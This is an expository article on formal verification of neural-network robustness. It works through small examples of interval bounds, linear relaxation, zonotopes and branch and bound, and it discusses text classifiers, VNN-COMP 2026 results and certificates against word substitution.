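# Formal verification of neural network robustness and what a verified region of inputs means

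## What a robustness proof says about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, with a few thousand to many billions of parameters adjusted during training. Researchers developed most of the verification methods on image classifiers. Since about 2019 they have also applied them to text classifiers, where it is much less obvious what the proof is about.

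The usual alternative is testing, which runs the network on one input at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, object that a test settles only one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible inputs open. This matters because networks often behave unpredictably between the tested points. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review a decade of work that followed the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Such changes are easy to find by deliberate search, but random changes rarely have this effect unless they are large. A network can therefore pass many random tests and still fail on inputs very close to the ones it passed.

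### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier with $n$ classes is a function $N: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$. It takes a vector of $m$ numbers and returns $n$ scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The margin of class $c$ at an input $x$ is the gap between its score and the best score among its rivals:

$$M_c(x) = N(x)_c - \max_{j \neq c} N(x)_j$$

If the margin is positive, the network assigns $x$ to class $c$. If the margin is large, the scores can change a lot before the assigned class does. How far the *input* can move before that happens also depends on how steeply the scores change near $x$.

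To say "nearby" at all, one needs a way to measure the size of a change, which mathematicians call a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes in all coordinates. If one coordinate moves by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the three norms give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The epsilon-ball around a point $\hat{x}$ is then the set of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

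$$B(\hat{x}, \epsilon) = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon\}$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this "ball" is a cube with sides of length $2\epsilon$, so it is also called an epsilon-cube, though many papers still write "ball". A box with its own lower and upper limit for each coordinate is a hyper-rectangle. The size of the region depends on the norm as well as on $\epsilon$. In 30 dimensions, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ fills only about two parts in a hundred trillion of the epsilon-cube around it.

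Local robustness is the property that most verification work tries to prove. Take a region $S$ of the input space (the literature usually says "subspace") and a class $c$. The network is locally robust on $S$ if

$$\text{for every } x \in S, \quad N(x) \text{ gives class } c.$$

Equivalently, the smallest margin $M_c(x)$ over all $x$ in $S$ is positive. This replaces infinitely many checks with a minimisation problem, which *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) sets up separately for each rival class.

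Suppose a network has two inputs and computes the class scores $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 0.5$. At the point $(0.6, 0.4)$ the scores are 1.6 and 1.1, so the first class wins by a margin of 0.5. The margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which falls fastest when both coordinates decrease together. The smallest margin is therefore $0.5 - 2\epsilon$ over an epsilon-cube around the point and $0.5 - \sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ over an $\ell_2$ ball. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the network is robust on the ball but not on the cube. At the corner $(0.3, 0.1)$ the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the second class wins. The failing inputs take up about 1.4% of the square, so fifty random tests would miss them roughly half the time. Failures are harder to find beyond this linear, two-dimensional case, because a 30-dimensional box has over a billion corners and a real network can fail in the interior even if it passes at every corner.

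A local robustness proof covers one region of inputs and guarantees nothing about neighboring regions. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would prefer to know whether a network is robust in the ball around every input, but that verifiers for this global property do not scale to networks as large as those local verifiers can handle. The common practice is to prove robustness around a sample of inputs and treat the result as an estimate for the rest.

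### From sentences to vectors

An image's vector has one number for each colour value of each pixel, so every point in the space is an image. Sentences have to be converted into vectors, and not every point in the resulting space corresponds to a sentence.

Several legislatures have proposed or passed rules requiring a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when a user asks. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) takes this requirement as one of its two main cases. To comply, the chatbot must first recognise the question. "Are you a robot?" is easy to recognise, but users also write "Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?" or "I'm a man, what about you?" They also mistype, so the chatbot should treat "Are you a robt?" and "Are you a ronot?" as the same question. The paper uses the R-U-A-Robot dataset, which holds 6,800 queries: 2,720 that call for disclosure,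 3,400 that do not, and 680 ambiguous ones that the paper counts with the first group as a precaution.

There are too many possible wordings to check one at a time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) makes the general point that the number of texts up to a given length grows exponentially with the length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but there is no list of the meaningful ones to check instead.

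Casadio and colleagues therefore work with vectors. An embedding $E$ is a function, usually a trained network, that turns a sentence into a vector of fixed length, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. They first use Sentence-BERT, an embedding built on a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), and train a small classifier $N$ on its output. The complete system is the composition $N \circ E$, which maps a sentence $s$ to its vector $E(s)$ and then to the class scores $N(E(s))$.

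The proof usually covers $N$ alone, for two reasons. The first is that $E$ takes text, and there is no continuous region around a piece of text to reason about. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives the lack of a convenient counterpart to the cube around an image as the basic difficulty of verification for language. The second reason is size. In safeNLP, a public set of verification problems that Casadio and three colleagues derived from this work, each classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, or about 4,000 parameters. Proofs about transformers are at a much earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of the attention mechanism in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on five sample inputs. This is progress, but still far from a proof about a whole embedding.

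Leaving $E$ out makes the guarantee conditional. If $N$ gives class $c$ throughout $S$, then the whole system gives class $c$ to any sentence whose vector falls inside $S$. This condition is easy to check for a particular sentence $s$ by computing $E(s)$ and comparing its 30 coordinates with the limits of the box. The proof does not establish whether the next rewording of "Are you a robot?" will fall inside $S$, which is an empirical question about $E$. Most points in $S$ correspond to no sentence, and two sentences with different meanings can have neighbouring vectors. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. Because of this gap, the choice of region (a cube around one embedded sentence, say, or a box around the sentence and its rewordings) matters much more for text than for images.

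### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification, which formally states the outputs allowed for a region of inputs. It can return a proof that every input in the region produces an allowed output, or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that produces a forbidden one. It can also fail to decide, either because its method is too coarse or because it runs out of time. In safeNLP, the time limit is 20 seconds per problem.

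Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a verifier's answers. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier can be one without being the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, and points out that a simple search for counterexamples meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search is not sound, because it also confirms any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

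Soundness is essential because a "proved" result from an unsound verifier is only evidence of robustness, like a test result. Completeness is harder to achieve in practice. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, verification is NP-complete, so the known complete methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) observes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete for this reason. Even a complete verifier can time out without an answer if its running time is limited.

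Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the annual competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for an incorrect result. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must produce the violating input. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, while a claim about infinitely many points has no such quick check. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and the worst performer had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Even when an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it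 can have bugs.

There is also a convention that trips up newcomers. Verification tools mostly work by searching for violations, so the user hands over a description of the *violation*, and the tool reports whether anything fits it. The logic is elementary: "every $x$ in $S$ gets class $c$" is true exactly when "some $x$ in $S$ gets another class" is false. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current standard language for such queries. For the toy classifier on the cube with $\epsilon = 0.3$, with X for the inputs and Y for the scores, the conditions in that language are:

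```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.7))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The first four lines describe the square, and the last line says that the first class does not score higher than the second. The point $(0.3, 0.1)$ meets all five conditions, so the query is satisfiable and the network is not robust on this square. If the square shrinks to $\epsilon = 0.2$, no point meets all five, and the query is unsatisfiable. Solvers usually print this result as "unsat", which here means that the network is proved robust on the smaller square. With more than two classes, the last line becomes a list of alternatives, one for each other class.

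Outside this standard, terminology varies. Szász and colleagues use "true" for a property that holds. In the literature review by Casadio and colleagues, "true" means that some input in the region reaches the target outputs, so if the target describes a violation, "true" means the network can violate the property. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, answer "No" when a violating input exists. Readers have to check the convention before reading any table of results.

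### Robust is not the same as right

A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same across a region of inputs, but not that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at a point, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong in the neighbourhood.

How much a robustness proof shows about correctness depends on the definition of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares each point in the region with the network's own output at the centre. A network that misclassifies the central input "Are you a robot?" as small talk can pass that check. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compare each point with the labelled class of the central input, so the same network fails because the centre itself is a counterexample. Both properties are called robustness, and other definitions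 in use are not equivalent to either.

Even in the stricter version, the specification assumes that the label a person gave to one sentence is correct for every vector in the region. If the region also contains the vector of a sentence that deserves a different label, a successful proof guarantees that the system misclassifies that sentence.

The opposite failure is a network that is robust because it ignores its input. Each of the 1,080 safeNLP problems requires the network to output the positive class for every point in a box built from a positive sentence and its variants. A network that answered "positive" to everything would satisfy all of them and be useless as a filter. Certified accuracy guards against this by measuring the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and is proven robust on by a verifier. On R-U-A-Robot, where half the queries are negative if ambiguous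 ones are counted as positive, the constant network would score about 50%.

### Verifiability

Most studies of text classifiers nonetheless lead with a simpler figure. Take regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ with intended classes $c_1, \dots, c_l$, and let $V(N, S_i, c_i)$ be 1 if the verifier proves that $N$ gives class $c_i$ everywhere in $S_i$, and 0 otherwise. Verifiability, also called the verification success rate, is the percentage of regions proved:

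$$\text{verifiability} = \frac{100\%}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} V(N, S_i, c_i)$$

A region with a known counterexample and one on which the verifier ran out of time both count as zero, so a low figure may reflect a fragile network or a weak tool. On the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, not all of them about robustness, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, or 59%. It found counterexamples for another 1,182, leaving about 6% undecided. On the same networks and specifications, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, or 16%. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal incomplete verifier that uses the same underlying library but ran without a graphics processor.

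## How a verifier proves a property over a whole region

The gap between α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple comes partly from hardware and partly from how each tool determines which outputs a network can produce for inputs in a region. The main methods can be shown on a network small enough to check by hand.

The network has two inputs and gives its two classes the scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Write $p = x_1+x_2$ and $q = x_1-x_2$ for the values that enter the two ReLU units. The margin of the class with the extra 1 is then

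$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q) + 1$$

The region is the epsilon-cube with $\epsilon = 0.4$ around the point $(0.4, 0)$, so $x_1$ runs from 0 to 0.8 and $x_2$ from −0.4 to 0.4. The property to prove is that $m$ is positive everywhere in this square. The property holds, with a smallest margin of 0.2, but several sound methods fail to prove it.

### Exact methods

A ReLU unit is two straight lines joined at zero: the unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If we fix the state of every unit, the whole network becomes one linear function. Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, then finds the minimum quickly. The example has four combinations of states:

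- If both units are active, $m = p - q + 1 = 2x_2 + 1$, which is at least 0.2.
- If only the unit on $p$ is active, $m = p + 1$, which is at least 1.
- If only the unit on $q$ is active, $m = 1 - q$, which falls to 0.2 at the point $(0.4, -0.4)$.
- Both units are inactive only at the point $(0, 0)$, where $m = 1$.

The smallest of these values is 0.2, so the network is robust on the square. The same calculation would have produced a counterexample if one existed. But the number of combinations doubles with every unit, so a safeNLP classifier, which has 128 ReLU units, has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations.

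Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verification is NP-complete because small ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, one must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between, so a condition on the network's output can force an input to be 0 or 1. Each condition in the list is encoded by one more unit. For "A or not B or C" that unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - (1 - B) - C)$, which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do. Typical cases are easier than the worst case, though. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner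 and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm delays splitting ReLU units into active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex method, a linear-programming algorithm that starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs a mismatch by changing one variable to match the other, which may break another constraint that it then has to repair. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Along the way, it derives tighter limits on all the variables, which often determine whether other units are active or inactive without splitting them. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine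 the states of all the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. On eight easy queries with a four-hour limit, no general-purpose solver solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each. Harder properties took much longer, including one that limits the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four, with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing. The 2026 competition used the same networks and the same ten properties, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them.

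Marabou is a direct successor to Reluplex and, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), began as a from-scratch re-implementation of it. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou now adds up the amounts by which the current assignment violates the ReLU relations and tries to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero and the other constraints hold, the assignment is a real counterexample.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact approach, and it hands the case-by-case work to a general optimisation solver. Suppose a ReLU unit has input $z$, with known limits $l < 0 < u$, and output $y$. A variable $\delta$ that may only be 0 or 1 records the unit's state:

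$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y = 0$. If the limits show that $z$ cannot change sign anywhere in the region, the unit is stable and needs no $\delta$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that running time follows the number of unstable units much more closely than the total number of units. They compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLU units. One averaged 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds per image. The other, trained differently, averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with ten times as many units but only 312 unstable ones took 46 seconds.

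This method also gave an exact error rate where earlier tools had given only a range. For one of these classifiers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a standard search for counterexamples had found errors on 4.11% of test images, and the best earlier verifier could only show that the true rate was at most 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether the network was robust on every image and found an error rate of 4.38%. Of the 1.71 percentage points between the earlier bounds, 1.44 were images on which the network was robust, and 0.27 were failures that the search had missed.

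All of this depends on good limits $l$ and $u$ for every unit before the solver starts. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough limits first and spend more time only on units whose state is still undetermined. On the 3.5-second classifier, nearly all the time went into computing limits, and the median image then needed no branching. Most later progress has come from making the limits tighter and faster to compute.

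### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation ignores the combinations of states and tracks a range for each unit. It starts from the limits on the inputs and computes limits for each layer from those of the layer before. For a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, the lowest possible output combines positive weights with the lower limits of the inputs and negative weights with the upper limits:

$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b$$

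Here $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ keeps the negative ones. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output limits are the ReLU of its input limits.

In the example, $p$ and $q$ both range from −0.4 to 1.2, so both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 1.2. The lowest margin these ranges allow is $0 - 1.2 + 1 = -0.2$. This lower bound is negative, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

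No input in the region produces that −0.2, which would require $\mathrm{ReLU}(p) = 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(q) = 1.2$ at the same time. $q$ reaches 1.2 only at the corner $(0.8, -0.4)$, where $p$ is 0.4 and the margin is 0.2. The method gets −0.2 because it treats $p$ and $q$ as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same two inputs.

Intervals are fast, since the whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times, but the error compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this incidentally when they split a verifier across two graphics processors and had to use intervals for some of the intermediate layers. Compared with the tighter method described next, the lower bounds on the outputs moved by up to 5.6 in a network labelled 256×4 and by up to 792 in one labelled 256×6. The bounds stayed sound, but a bound that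 is off by 792 is too loose to prove anything useful. Intervals are still common as a first pass, and in training, where a network can adapt to them.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, keep the inputs in the formula until the last step. They replace each unstable ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

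The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from $l$ to $u$. With $l = -0.4$ and $u = 1.2$, it is $0.75z + 0.3$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. The area between the lines is a relaxation of the ReLU, since it contains every input-output pair the unit can produce over this range and some that it can't. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same upper line if $\delta$ may take fractional values.

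The calculation then works backward from the output. The margin rises with $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ and falls with $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, so a lower bound on $m$ needs the lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ and the upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$:

$$m \;\ge\; \alpha p - (0.75q + 0.3) + 1 \;=\; (\alpha - 0.75)\,x_1 + (\alpha + 0.75)\,x_2 + 0.7$$

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so its minimum over the square is at a corner, and the signs of the two coefficients determine which one. With $\alpha = 1$ the minimum is at $(0, -0.4)$ and equals 0. This is better than the −0.2 from intervals, but a margin of 0 is a tie between the classes, so the answer is still "unknown". In a deeper network the same substitution continues layer by layer until only the inputs are left. Each ReLU first needs its own $l$ and $u$, and computing tight values for these takes further backward passes, so the method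 needs much more computation than intervals.

The calculation starts with $\alpha = 1$ because the usual rule for a fixed slope picks 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here slope 1 leaves an area of 0.32 and slope 0 leaves 0.96. The best bound comes from a slope of 0.75, even though that leaves an area of 0.48. In the formula above, the guaranteed margin is $0.4\alpha - 0.2$ for slopes up to 0.75 and $0.4 - 0.4\alpha$ beyond that, so it peaks at 0.1, which proves the property. At that slope the coefficient of $x_1$ is zero, so the bound no longer has to allow for the worst-case value of $x_1$. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, so no rule based on one unit at a time can determine it.

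α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights. It can stop at any time without risking soundness, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. In the example it does not have to find 0.75 exactly, since any slope strictly between 0.5 and 1 proves the property. With slope 0 the bound is −0.2, no better than intervals.

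Even the best slope gives only half of the true margin of 0.2. No method that encloses each ReLU separately can do better here. At the point $(0.4, -0.4)$ the upper line lets $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ be 0.9 when it is really 0.8, and no choice of lower line removes that error. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, refer to this limit as the convex relaxation barrier. The way around it is to use inequalities that involve several units at once. For instance, everywhere in the square,

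$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p) \le 0.4 - x_2$$

It follows that $m \ge 0.6 + x_2 \ge 0.2$, and this bound is exact. Finding such inequalities for every group of units in a real network would take far too long, so Shmuel and Katz generate them only for a few units that look likely to matter. On digit classifiers, this let Marabou solve 49% more queries with 17% less running time.

The barrier's practical effect depends on the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the distances that incomplete verifiers could guarantee on several small digit classifiers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would be verifiable only up to about 0.05. The gap is probably smaller now, since those verifiers predate adjustable slopes. It is also smaller for networks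 trained using the verifier's bounds.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes a whole set of points by a centre and a list of directions, with a separate weight between −1 and 1 for each direction. The square in the example is

$$x_1 = 0.4 + 0.4e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.4e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ each range over $[-1, 1]$. Linear layers act on a zonotope exactly, and here they give $p = 0.4 + 0.4e_1 + 0.4e_2$ and $q = 0.4 + 0.4e_1 - 0.4e_2$. Because $p$ and $q$ share the symbols $e_1$ and $e_2$, the description keeps the connection between them that intervals lose.

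A ReLU can bend a zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope, so the method encloses each unstable unit between two parallel lines. In the example these are $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.3$. A new symbol covers the gap between them, and the unit's output becomes $0.75z + 0.15 + 0.15e$. With $e_3$ as the new symbol for $p$ and $e_4$ for $q$, the margin comes to

$$m = 1 + 0.6e_2 + 0.15e_3 - 0.15e_4$$

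The symbol $e_1$ has cancelled. The lowest possible value is $1 - 0.6 - 0.15 - 0.15 = 0.1$, which proves the property.

This matches the best result from linear relaxation, but only because the example is symmetric. The zonotope's lower line must have the same slope as its upper line, and here that slope happens to be the best one. In general, the method has no slope to adjust, and its lower line allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. But it gives limits for every unit in the network in a single forward pass. That pass takes more computation as the number of unstable units grows, since each one adds a symbol.

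Star sets generalise zonotopes by allowing any linear constraints on the weights instead of only the limits −1 and 1. A verifier can then cut a set in two where a ReLU switches state and follow both pieces exactly. This splitting brings back the exponential growth. In *NNV3*, which describes a tool built around star sets, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) note that exact analysis can become intractable for large networks. For those networks, they offer a mode that runs the network on samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee, not a proof about every point.

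### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of relaxation with the completeness of checking cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. If not, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two subproblems, with that unit active in one and inactive in the other, and computes a bound for each. It drops the subproblems with positive bounds and splits the others again. The property is proved when no subproblems remain. In practice, tools also look for counterexamples along the way by running the network on promising inputs.

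Suppose the verifier uses the fixed slope of 1, which gave a bound of 0, and splits on the sign of $q$. If $q$ is negative, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ is exactly 0 and the margin is at least 1. If $q$ is positive, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ is exactly $q$, and the bound becomes

$$m \ge p - q + 1 = 2x_2 + 1 \ge 0.2$$

Both bounds are positive, which proves the property, and 0.2 is the true minimum. This method needed two cases instead of the four needed by the exact method. On large networks the reduction is very large, because the verifier never checks most of the possible combinations individually.

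Splitting on $p$ instead goes less well. In the half where $p$ is negative, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ is 0, and the bound is the minimum of $-0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7$. Over the whole square that is −0.2, which is worse than before the split. The minimum is at $(0.8, -0.4)$, where $p$ is positive, so that point does not even belong to this half of the problem. The verifier has to use the fact that $p \le 0$. β-CROWN does this by adding $\beta p$ to the bound for some number $\beta \ge 0$. Since $\beta p$ is never positive in this half, the result is still a valid lower bound:

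$$m \ge (\beta - 0.75)\,x_1 + (\beta + 0.75)\,x_2 + 0.7$$

With $\beta = 0.75$ the bound rises from −0.2 to 0.1, and the same method gives 0.1 in the other half. So splitting on $p$ can prove the property, but the bound is no better than the one the best slope gave without splitting. It matters a great deal which unit is split, and verifiers use heuristics to choose it.

α,β-CROWN gets its name from these two sets of adjustable numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the β terms remove the need to solve a separate linear program for every subproblem. Everything becomes matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems together. Ren and colleagues recorded the tool's search trees for five image classifiers and found that bounds rarely got worse as splits accumulated. For four of the classifiers, they never worsened along at least 97% of the paths. Ren and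 colleagues used this regularity to try several splits at once instead of checking each step, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLU units. In the example, it can prove the property with interval bounds alone by repeatedly halving the range of $x_1$ wherever the bound is not yet positive, and five boxes are enough. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with five, better than text classifiers, because halving each of 30 coordinates once produces over a billion boxes.

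### Tools and network sizes in 2026

α,β-CROWN has won the annual competition every year since 2021. In 2026 it scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had NeuralSAT in second place and PyRAT in third. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and it was one of five tools with no incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds on a graphics processor with branch and bound. Zonotopes remain competitive too: PyRAT is built on them, and Vibecheck includes them among its methods.

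The problems α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or by counterexample, cover a wide range of sizes:

| Problem set | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | text classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| ViT | small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
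| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 | image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network here, but its set has only 18 problems, and some of them let just a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller and much harder, partly because attention uses operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team had removed problems that basic linear bounds could solve. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the set contains few if any known counterexamples, so false proofs would mostly go undetected, and ACT had ten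 incorrect results on other sets.

Memory is the other limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard implementations keep all the weights, and the matrices of coefficients for the bounds, on one graphics processor. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights fill about 4 gigabytes, they found that computing CROWN bounds for a batch of inputs needed nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work across two processors halved the memory used on each. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights or anything else, so splitting up the weights has a limited effect on total memory use.

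The text classifiers in safeNLP are small enough that both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems. The network is robust on 418 of the boxes and has a counterexample in each of the other 662, so we can check what "unknown" meant for the weaker tools. SuperSimple, which uses adjustable slopes but never splits, found all 662 counterexamples and proved 161 properties. The network was robust in all 257 problems it left undecided. Based on SuperSimple's results alone, verifiability would be reported as 15%, when the true figure is 39%.

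For larger networks, nobody knows the true robust accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained with recent robust-training methods, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. For $\epsilon = 2/255$ on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version of it had 60.3%. The verifier timed out on another 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so it is unclear which is more robust.

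## Proofs for models that read words: substitutions, transformers and random smoothing

The verifiers described so far start from a region of vectors. For a classifier that reads words one at a time, a verifier can instead start from a set of sentences. Such a classifier looks up each word's fixed vector in a table, and a network turns the sequence of vectors into class scores. The table replaces the sentence embedding $E$ that most proofs leave out, so a proof can cover the whole path from the words to the answer. The large number of sentences in the set is still a difficulty.

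### Lists of allowed substitutes

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word $x_i$ in a sentence $x$ a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed substitutes, which includes the word itself. Their proof covers every combination:

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\}$$

Because the choices for each word multiply, a sentence of 10 words with 5 choices each has $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, versions. The film reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset for classifying reviews as positive or negative, are much longer. The median review has $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$.

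The lists come from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018). It takes a word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, drops any that are too far away, and uses a language model to reject substitutes that make the text much less likely. In that attack, each substitution could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original sentence, so it is clear exactly which sentences a certificate covers.

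To cover all the combinations at once, they draw a box around the vectors of each word's substitutes. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among the substitutes to the largest. If the vectors had two coordinates and "made", "produced" and "delivered" were at $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$, the box would run from 1 to 3 in both coordinates. A 10-word sentence gets ten boxes, so with 300 coordinates per word, 3,000 intervals cover all 9.8 million sentences. Interval bound propagation then carries these intervals through the network.

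The box also contains points that are not words, such as the corner $(1,3)$ in this example. The proof has to hold at those points too, so it can fail even if the network handles every real combination correctly. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by passing the word vectors through a small trainable layer before drawing the boxes. Training can then rearrange the vectors so that the boxes fit them more closely.

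Some of their networks also multiply one varying quantity by another, which a plain ReLU network never does. Interval bounds are easy to compute for such a product, because its smallest and largest values occur at the endpoints of the two ranges. If one number is between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products of the endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is between −4 and 8.

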